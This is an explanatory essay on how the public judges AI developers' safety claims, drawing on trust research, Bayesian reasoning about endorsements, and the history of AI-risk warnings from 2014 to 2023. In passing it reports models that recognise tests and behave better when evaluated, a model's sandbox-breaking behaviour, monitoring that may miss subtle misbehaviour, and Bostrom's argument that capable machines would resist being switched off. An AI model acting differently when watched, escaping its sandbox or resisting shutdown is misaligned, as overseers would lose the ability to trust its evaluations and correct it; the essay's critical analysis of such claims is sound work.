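# Public trust in AI developers' safety claims: spokespeople, evaluators and auditors

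## How people judge a safety claim they cannot check

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also publish much of what the public knows about the dangers of those models. When one of these developers releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and the risks it found. System cards contain safety claims, which are statements that a model, a test result or a company practice keeps risk acceptably low. Very few people outside the companies have the access or the training to check these claims. Everyone else relies on a credibility intermediary, a person or organisation whose word they accept instead of checking. Since 2014, these intermediaries have included celebrities, scientists, chief executives, company boards, outside testers and auditors.

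On 22 September 2026, for example, Anthropic published a report on its model Claude Opus 5.5, the *System Card* (2026), which gives the company's overall assessment that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company refers readers to a second document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for the argument that the risk is low. That report is dated August, and the company published it with redactions.

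That argument has eight numbered claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four sub-claims, two of which it rates at most "somewhat unlikely", so it reaches the stronger conclusion by combining weaker ones. A further claim is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

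To test any of this, a layperson would need the models, their training records, the logs of what they did inside the company, the redacted passages, and enough knowledge of machine learning to tell a good test from a bad one. Even that might not be enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The problem persisted in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two newest models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model had. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, but still rated the risk as low.

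### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to place trust well, which includes refusing it to sources that don't deserve it. She distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which is whether a source deserves trust. She objected to the common complaint that the public trusts too little, because more trust is bad if it goes to untrustworthy sources.

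People who cannot check a safety claim can err by believing a source that doesn't deserve it or, in the less discussed case, by rejecting one that does. Public doubt about genetically modified food may be an example of the second error. A writer in IPS Journal notes that about 88% of scientists surveyed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science regarded such food as safe, while the share of Americans who agreed had dropped to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. The same writer says that most people cannot assess safety claims about machine learning, any more than they can evaluate the methods of a vaccine trial, so their trust depends heavily on the institutions that develop, sell and regulate the technology. People can trust some of these institutions more than others. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in government,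 in AI companies and in AI technology separately, and found that trust in government was associated with support for regulation, while trust in AI companies and in AI technology was associated with less support for restrictions.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, is the standard account in management research of what makes an organisation worth trusting. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor that party, which is a fair description of the public's position toward an AI developer. It names three grounds for trust: ability, which is competence in the matter at hand; benevolence, which is goodwill toward the trusting party apart from any profit motive; and integrity, which is sticking to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable.

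These are worth keeping apart because people arguing about a safety claim often seem to be disputing one of them when they are really disputing another. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, Anthropic's "low" rating could be sincere and still wrong. No evidence of the company's good character resolves that doubt about its ability. A reader who suspects that the company would shade its rating to get a product out doubts its integrity, and better tests don't help with that because the same company would report the results.

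Most people encounter an organisation only through someone who speaks for it. The sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), called the places where outsiders meet the human representatives of an "expert system" its "access points". He used "expert systems" to mean bodies of technical and professional knowledge such as medicine or aviation, not software. A nervous passenger cannot inspect the engines, so she watches the cabin crew. Their calm gives her some information, though they have not inspected the engines either. A chief executive's television interview or a researcher's podcast appearance is an access point to an AI developer, and audiences will treat the speaker's manner as evidence about tests the speaker may not have run.

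Susan Shapiro, also a sociologist, studied the institutions that are supposed to make such reliance safe. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) examines dealings in which people depend on agents they don't know and cannot watch, as investors depend on fund managers. Societies respond by appointing guardians such as auditors, licensing bodies, regulators and insurers. But the public doesn't know the guardians and cannot watch them either. A second layer of guardians has the same problem, and each layer creates new openings for abuse, as when an auditor comes to serve the firm that pays for the audit. Similarly, when an outsider tests an AI model, the public has to trust the tester instead of the developer, which helps only if the tester is easier to judge.

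### How much a source's name moves opinion

An old experiment gives some idea of how strongly people respond to the name on a claim. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had students in a Yale history course read short articles on four disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and the same text ended with the name of a trusted source for some students and a distrusted one for others. The submarine article was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier, presented as a general opinion survey, 93.7% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.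 Each student read two articles attributed to trusted sources and two attributed to distrusted ones.

Right after the reading, the share of cases in which opinion had moved toward the article, minus the share in which it had moved away, was 23.0% under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted ones. The gap was widest for the submarine article, at 36.0% under the trusted name and zero under the distrusted one. For the cinema article, the distrusted name did slightly better. Students learned about as much from distrusted sources such as *Pravda*, but were persuaded less. They answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly under trusted names and 81.5% under distrusted ones.

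Four weeks later, the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net shifts of about 12% and 14% respectively. Hovland and Weiss's explanation is that readers at first reject the argument because they distrust its source, but later recall the argument without thinking of the source. Among students who had disagreed with a distrusted source beforehand, 93.4% could name it immediately after reading, but only 55.3% could a month later.

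The study was small. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and they read what their lecturer gave them, which is unlike browsing the news. There was no neutral source, so nobody can tell from the data whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or *Pravda*'s reduced it. The researchers expected the delayed effect to fail where a position and its source are so closely tied that people think of both together. "Anthropic rates its own model as low-risk" looks like such a case, but people could easily forget the source of a claim like "Experts have found the models to be safe."

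The texts were identical, so trust varied while the quality of the arguments stayed fixed. But a student who knew nothing about reactors had good reason to give more weight to Oppenheimer than to *Pravda*, so the result doesn't show that the students were gullible. The remaining question is how much more weight Oppenheimer's name deserved.

### What an endorsement is worth

Probability theory has an exact answer, and it is short:

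posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The prior odds are a person's odds before hearing the endorsement, and the posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the source endorses claims of this kind when they are true, divided by how often it endorses them when they are false.

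Suppose a reader gives a safety claim a 50% chance of being true, and then a checker who approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones approves it. Approval is nine times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, and the reader's belief rises to 90%. Now suppose the approval comes from a speaker who endorses everything. Approval is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so belief stays at 50%, however famous, likeable or sincere the speaker is. The table adds two more cases. All the numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real evaluator.

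| Source | Approves true claims | Approves false claims | Likelihood ratio | Belief after approval (from 50%) | Belief after refusal (from 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful checker | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| Very strict checker | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% | 41% |
| Lenient checker | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Endorses everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | never refuses |

The lenient checker approves as many true claims as the careful one. They differ only in how they judge false claims, so a test on sound models alone would not distinguish them. The very strict checker rejects most true claims, so its rejection is weak evidence that a claim is false, but its approval is stronger evidence than anyone else's that a claim is true. A critic who condemns every model is as uninformative as a speaker who praises every model, because neither one's verdict depends on the model.

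A reader's conclusion also depends on how likely she thought the claim was beforehand. A sceptic who gives the claim only a 10% chance of being true starts at odds of 1 to 9, and the careful checker's approval raises them to even odds, or 50%. She and the first reader still disagree, although both have seen the same evidence and reasoned correctly.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

No one gives the public these percentages, so people have to estimate them from outside. The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a version of this problem in which a novice must choose between two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert herself. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the two experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. All five apply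 when a developer calls a risk low and a critic disputes it, though they don't work equally well.

**Arguments.** Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. Whether a particular training process could have produced hidden misalignment is esoteric for nearly everyone. But the novice can still follow the dispute, and if one side answers every objection while the other answers none, that is some sign of who knows more. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, for example, the commentator thezvi disputes Anthropic's judgement that its newest model falls short of a threshold for speeding up AI research, and cites an outside estimate against it. A reader who can't assess the estimate can still see whether the company replies to it. Goldman warns against also rewarding quick, smooth answers, because people can buy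 polish. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that demeanour is an especially poor guide wherever there is a lucrative market for it, as there is at access points.

**Agreement from other experts.** Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show why counting the experts who agree with a claim can mislead. Suppose a guru endorses a claim and one of his followers then endorses it too. The follower's endorsement further supports the claim only if he is more likely to agree with the guru when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower agrees 100% of the time in both cases, so the ratio of the two chances is 1 and his endorsement adds nothing, nor would those of ten thousand followers like him. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, if he does so just as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. With the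 illustrative numbers used earlier, two careful checkers who work independently raise a 50% belief to odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If the second merely copies the first, belief stays at the 90% reached after the first check.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's opinion can add support to the first's. The second expert may have evidence of her own, or she may check the first expert's reasons for mistakes and find none. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, checked Anthropic's reasons for the "low" rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but they say it made no redactions and that they changed none of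 their conclusions in the process. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the methodology and affirmed that the risk is low. METR's agreement gives the rating some support, since a reviewer looking for errors might have found a fatal one, but less than a separate investigation would, because any fact missing from Anthropic's report would be missing from METR's review too. Help Net Security reports that METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the firm Frontier Design tested the November model before release, which gave them evidence of their own.

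Likewise, the four weaker sub-claims in the Risk Report together support a conclusion of "very unlikely" only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. If models that recognise tests have distorted several of them at once, the combined evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, its own model, and a reader may reasonably wonder how independent that review is.

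**Credentials and appraisals.** A novice can ask how other experts rate the people making the claim. Goldman treats a degree or an accreditation as a kind of agreement in advance, because the certifying body has concluded that the holder knows the field's methods and accepts its basic facts. A credential is therefore about as reliable as the field behind it. A doctorate in machine learning is decent evidence that someone can train a model and measure its performance, but much weaker evidence that they can judge the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, a skill no examiner has been able to test against results. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, and he cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions as a case where credentials were plentiful and the expertise doubtful.

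**Interests and biases.** Evidence about a source's interests and biases is often the easiest for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone lied, because companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs they already expected to do well. But a reader who knows that company-funded studies rarely reach unfavourable conclusions should give less weight to another favourable one. The lenient checker's row in the table shows this case.

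Anthropic has a financial interest in a rating of "low", which is good for its share price, because it filed for a public share offering on 26 October 2026. But in that filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company admitted that its monitoring does not cover every deployment of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour. An admission against one's own interest normally has a high likelihood ratio, because a company would rarely make it if it were false. This one deserves somewhat less weight, since companies selling shares list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it is still evidence. Critics have interests too, in attention, in funding, or in a rival company, and Goldman notes that quite often both experts in a dispute have something to gain.

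Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, because novices can later check some claims that only experts can assess now. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. If a forecaster keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that the forecaster must know something about the subject, without learning any astronomy.

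Claims about catastrophic risk are close to the worst case for this method. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and a critic puts it at 10% (these numbers are also only illustrative). If a year passes without a catastrophe, that outcome had a 99% chance by the developer's estimate and a 90% chance by the critic's. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so someone who began undecided should now favour the developer by about 52 to 48. A longer period without a catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but only if the models stayed the same, and they change every few months. If a catastrophe does happen, the novice learns who was right too late to act on it.

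People can judge a speaker better from smaller, more frequent claims and from changes of mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, described the alignment risk from a comparable model as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the rating to "low". An outsider cannot tell whether the July rating was too generous or the risk had grown, but she can see that the company's ratings can get worse, unlike those of a speaker who endorses everything. The commentator's verdict on the November model has the same small merit, because he tentatively agreed with Anthropic about misalignment but disagreed with its judgement about AI research.

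*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute on its merits, and doubts that assessing the experts instead will reliably lead them to a better justified judgement. Goldman himself called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". He conceded that jurors, for instance, cannot look up the records of the witnesses in front of them, and he left open what kinds of intermediaries might give people reasons for trust that would otherwise be blind.

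## Celebrities, scientists and executives as the public voices, 2014 to 2023

By 2014 a few academics had worked out an argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but almost nobody outside their circle had heard it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine can be extremely capable whatever its goal is, and that nearly any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If its builders get the goal slightly wrong, they may never get the chance to correct it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made a related technical point. If a machine optimises a quantity that depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extreme values, even if people care a great deal about them.

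Most of the public heard about the possible dangers of AI from Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Stephen Hawking, a cosmologist. Shermer quotes both men in *Apocalypse A.I*. In 2014, Musk tweeted that Bostrom's book was worth reading and that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". Later that year, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Earlier, in May, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) had used the release of a Johnny Depp film to urge newspaper readers to take the subject seriously. The article's credits list three physicists and one AI researcher, Russell. Three of the four sat on the advisory board of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival (University of Cambridge,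 2014).

Bostrom and Russell had made a conditional claim about what would happen if people built a certain kind of machine and gave it the wrong goal. A headline with Hawking's name on it reads more like a forecast, and Hawking had no special knowledge to base one on. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced how warnings from prestigious people shaped the view of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and called their knowledge of AI "questionable" while granting their eminence in other fields. That seems right, but someone passing on a warning doesn't need to be an expert if they choose their experts well and repeat them accurately. Hawking's endorsement was about as reliable as his judgement of Russell, and anyone who wanted better evidence could read Russell's own work.

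### The 2015 letter and the researchers who disagreed

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the op-ed, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In January 2015 the institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signers on 11 January, and the institute's page now shows 11,251 signatures. Musk and Hawking signed, but most of the prominent signers knew the field, including Russell, the president of the main AI research society, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work underlies modern machine learning.

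The letter they signed recommends research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and refers to "potential pitfalls", but does not mention extinction or superintelligence. CNET nevertheless reported in its headline that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines". The mild wording allowed LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, to sign even though both thought fears of a machine takeover were misplaced. Their signatures therefore did not show support for Hawking's warning, which both men criticized.

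Other researchers objected openly. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, called AI a tool, not a threat, and later pointed out that Hawking and some of the others raising the alarm did not work in AI. In 2016 Etzioni polled fellows of the AI research society about when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

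Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the book's impact, which was its account of why superintelligence might go badly. He had asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive, but the dispute was about what would happen then. Bostrom's side had its own survey, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a response to the Musk and Hawking headlines. The most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines to match people in most professions this century but found the date very hard to predict, though only 29 of the 100 scientists approached had answered. The two polls covered different levels of machine ability, but their results were fairly similar.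 Much of the disagreement was over whether a danger several decades away deserved work now.

### What OpenAI asked people to take on trust

Musk moved from warning about AI to funding it. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched OpenAI as co-chairs. They presented it as a non-profit research company that would work for all of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents, and its backers had committed $1 billion. Outsiders could check whether the papers appeared, but not whether the founders would stay unconstrained once the research became expensive or whether the full $1 billion would arrive. OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors.

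OpenAI's commitment to openness worried some of the people who took AI risk most seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps the least careful builder. Bostrom raised a similar concern. OpenAI's leaders privately agreed with part of this within weeks. In emails that the company released in 2024, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, responded to Alexander's essay by telling Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". The public continued to take the "Open" in OpenAI's name to mean that the company would share its research.

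In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The company declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It also promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was an unusual promise for a company, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival was value-aligned and close to success, and no outsider had standing to enforce the promise. Eleven months later the company created a "capped-profit" arm, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. It explained that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and said that the non-profit board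 stayed in control and the Charter came before returns. The reason was plausible, but people who had relied on the 2015 announcement had no say in the change.

GPT-2 was the first model that OpenAI asked the public to believe was dangerous. In February 2019 the company described a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) but released only a much smaller version, citing "malicious applications" such as fake news and spam. Outside researchers therefore could not test the claim on the full model. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon asked what withholding the model could achieve when many groups were working on the same kind of technology. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wanted the field to start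 discussing publication norms before the stakes rose.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size replication that August and estimated its computing cost at about $50,000. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Critics took this to mean the danger had been imaginary, while the company could say that caution had done little harm and given others time to prepare. The outcome gives little evidence for choosing between these accounts. There was stronger support for Lipton's objection, since the replication showed that OpenAI could not control access for long.

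### Whom Americans trusted in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) measured how much Americans trusted the people building AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018, soon after the Charter appeared, and matched them to the population on gender, age, race and education. Each respondent saw five organisations or groups chosen at random from a list of 15, and rated their confidence, from none at all to a great deal, that each would develop AI for the public's benefit.

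Half of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to build AI, 49% in the US military and 44% in tech companies. Facebook came last, and more than four in ten had no confidence in it at all. The survey followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data, but Facebook had also done badly in a pilot in July 2017, before the scandal. For managing AI, the figures were 41% for tech companies and 26% for the federal government.

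Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge that their wording covers only the public-interest side of trust, which is mostly what Mayer and his colleagues call benevolence, and leaves out competence and honesty. OpenAI appeared on the list as an example of a non-profit, and respondents who hovered over the name read that it "seeks to develop safe AI". So the survey partly measured confidence in a description close to OpenAI's own. In an exploratory analysis, trust didn't predict whether a person supported developing AI, unlike in earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology.

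The fuller report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) includes an experiment that used both celebrities. Some respondents read a short article on the danger of a US–China arms race in AI that quoted Musk, and others read one that quoted Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The Musk article lowered agreement with more US spending on military AI by 27%, while the Hawking article made little difference. Because the two articles made different appeals, the result doesn't show that Musk was the better messenger. Hovland and Weiss had avoided this problem by keeping the text fixed and changing only the name of its source.

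AI researchers and the US public trusted different institutions. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), researchers' trust in the United Nations averaged 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.06 for the US public. An institution that reassures researchers may therefore do little to reassure the public.

### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Within days, the Future of Life Institute circulated a second open letter, which asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Russell, both specialists in the field, signed it, as did non-specialists including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but none of the leading developers paused.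 Early versions of the list included some people who had not signed, among them LeCun. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. He may have been sincere, but a pause by the leading developers would also have helped his new company catch up.

Hinton, who was 75, had not signed. He told the *New York Times* in May that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job at Google, which he had now done. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also said Google had acted very responsibly. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that the company remained committed to a responsible approach and was learning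 to understand emerging risks while "innovating boldly".

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. He said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He proposed a federal agency to license models above a certain level of capability, with safety standards and independent audits. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". Altman is an entrepreneur and investor, not a researcher, so his claim to expertise rested mainly on knowing what his company was building.

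Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 initial signers included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three developers: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hassabis and Amodei are both scientists by training. Other signers, such as Bill Gates and the climate writer Bill McKibben, were well known for different work. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign and continued to call such fears overblown.

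### Why speaking against one's own interest persuades

At the Senate hearing, Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". Psychologists had deliberately produced the same kind of surprise decades earlier.

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams invented a convict, Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, for *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read an argument for either more lenient or stricter courts, attributed either to Napolitano or to a respected public official. According to Aronson's later textbook, *The Social Animal*, the convict persuaded nobody when he argued for leniency, and opinion moved slightly away from him. When he argued for stricter courts, he was as effective as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the study to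 argue that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied what listeners think when a speaker takes an unexpected position. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how participants read about a western town whose main employer was polluting a river, then read a speech in favour of protecting the environment by a lawyer running for mayor. The researchers varied the lawyer's background (industrial or environmental interests) and his audience (company workers, or environmentalists and business people who relied on tourism). The speech was more persuasive when it went against what people would expect from his background or audience.

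Listeners could doubt the lawyer for two separate reasons. If he had an environmental background, they thought him sincere but suspected that his background skewed his view of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. If he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, they doubted that he meant it, which is reporting bias. When neither bias could explain his position, the most likely remaining explanation was that the facts supported it.

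Hinton's resignation addressed reporting bias about as well as any public act could, since Google's pay no longer gave him a reason to keep quiet. It did not address knowledge bias, because after fifty years of working on neural networks he may overrate what they can do. Altman's answer about equity also addressed reporting bias.

Wood notes that earlier studies did not always find this effect. She also predicted that listeners who strongly disagree with a position will attribute it to bias whether or not it serves the speaker's interests. If she is right, people who find the idea of extinction by AI absurd will look for a motive when an executive warns of it.

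### Whether the executives had something to gain

The weight listeners should give the 2023 warnings depends heavily on whether the people who gave them lost anything by doing so. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose an executive with nothing to gain would warn of catastrophe 60% of the time if the danger were real and 6% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so his warning should raise a listener's confidence that the danger is real from 50% to 91%. If warning brings him attention, investors or convenient laws, he might do it 40% of the time when there is no danger. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and his warning should raise the listener's confidence only to 60%.

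Altman's statement about equity was close to true but incomplete. OpenAI's website said that summer that he held no equity directly and had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that he also had stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. Even without those stakes, running such a prominent company brings power and standing, so having no equity did not mean he had nothing to gain. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes how advertising agencies make praise look disinterested by paying people to pose online as delighted customers, sometimes with deliberate typos. Nobody has shown that Altman was acting a part like that.

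Critics who dismiss the warnings as hype say that calling a product potentially world-ending is a way of calling it powerful. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) links AI researchers' long habit of bold claims partly to opportunism, in keeping with the start-up slogan "fake it till you make it". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose work the pause letter had cited, responded that the letter exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers. The warnings did not deter investors. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI five months after the company withheld GPT-2, and Anthropic announced $450 million in new funding a week before Amodei signed the extinction statement. Investors may, however, have been attracted by the products and ignored the warnings.

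The best reply is that some of these people said the same things before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, which is hard to see as marketing for ChatGPT. Knowledge bias remains, however, because people who believed early on that AI would be immensely powerful were the ones who founded companies to build it. Sincere people selected for that belief would likely give these warnings whether or not the belief is correct.

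The second charge is regulatory capture, in which the rules or the regulator end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, for instance because a licence keeps out new competitors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and favoured regulation, warned senators about rules so burdensome that only big companies could comply. Ng said in October 2023 that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and run. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of heavy lobbying.

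Altman had told the senators that strict licensing should apply only to the most capable systems and should not slow small companies, researchers or open-source projects. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hinton replied to Ng that his own departure from Google did not fit the theory. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its Llama models and would have suffered most from limits on open release. His dismissal of the danger therefore suited his employer, just as the licensing proposal suited OpenAI.

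A company's response to a specific proposed rule is a better test than its motives. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to soften the draft AI Act, and had argued in a written submission that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. A week after his Senate testimony, Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. One can consistently support licensing for future models and oppose strict duties on current ones. But Durbin had heard the company ask for rules that did not yet exist, and the request had so far placed no burden on it.

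I would therefore treat Hinton's warning as much stronger evidence than the executives' warnings, and theirs as only somewhat better than no evidence. An executive who says AI might kill everyone but continues to build it is also making an implicit safety claim, that the world is safer with his company among the developers. Anthropic made this argument explicitly in March 2023, when it said that having safety-focused developers at the frontier was better than leaving it to others. That claim is entirely in the company's interest, and a frank warning about the technology does not support it.

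### What several hundred signatures add

Goldman's example of the guru and his followers showed that when people copy one another's opinions, their agreement adds no support for a claim. Most signers of the extinction statement were not copying. Bengio and Hinton, for example, can each assess an argument about neural networks. But even people who judge for themselves can be limited by having the same evidence.

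Suppose a single body of evidence has an 80% chance of pointing toward danger if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Each expert studies it alone, reads it correctly 90% of the time, and signs if it seems to point toward danger. One signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 to 0.26, or about 2.8. The table compares experts who share this evidence with experts who each have separate evidence of the same quality. In both cases, all the experts sign, and the reader initially puts the chance of danger at 50%.

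| Number of signers | Belief if each has separate evidence | Belief if all share the same evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% |

When the signers all rely on the same evidence, extra signatures can only confirm that the experts have read it correctly. They cannot make the evidence itself any better, so belief stays at 80% whether ten people sign or 350.

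Several of the real signers had ties to the same organisations, and several signed more than one letter, so adding up the signatures counts some people two or three times. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the 2015 letter followed a private conference organised by the Future of Life Institute and partly funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both the institute and CSER. All three CSER founders signed that letter, as did several of its advisers, including Hawking and Musk. Russell, Musk, Bengio and Wozniak signed again in March 2023. Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis, who had all signed in 2015, also signed the extinction statement.

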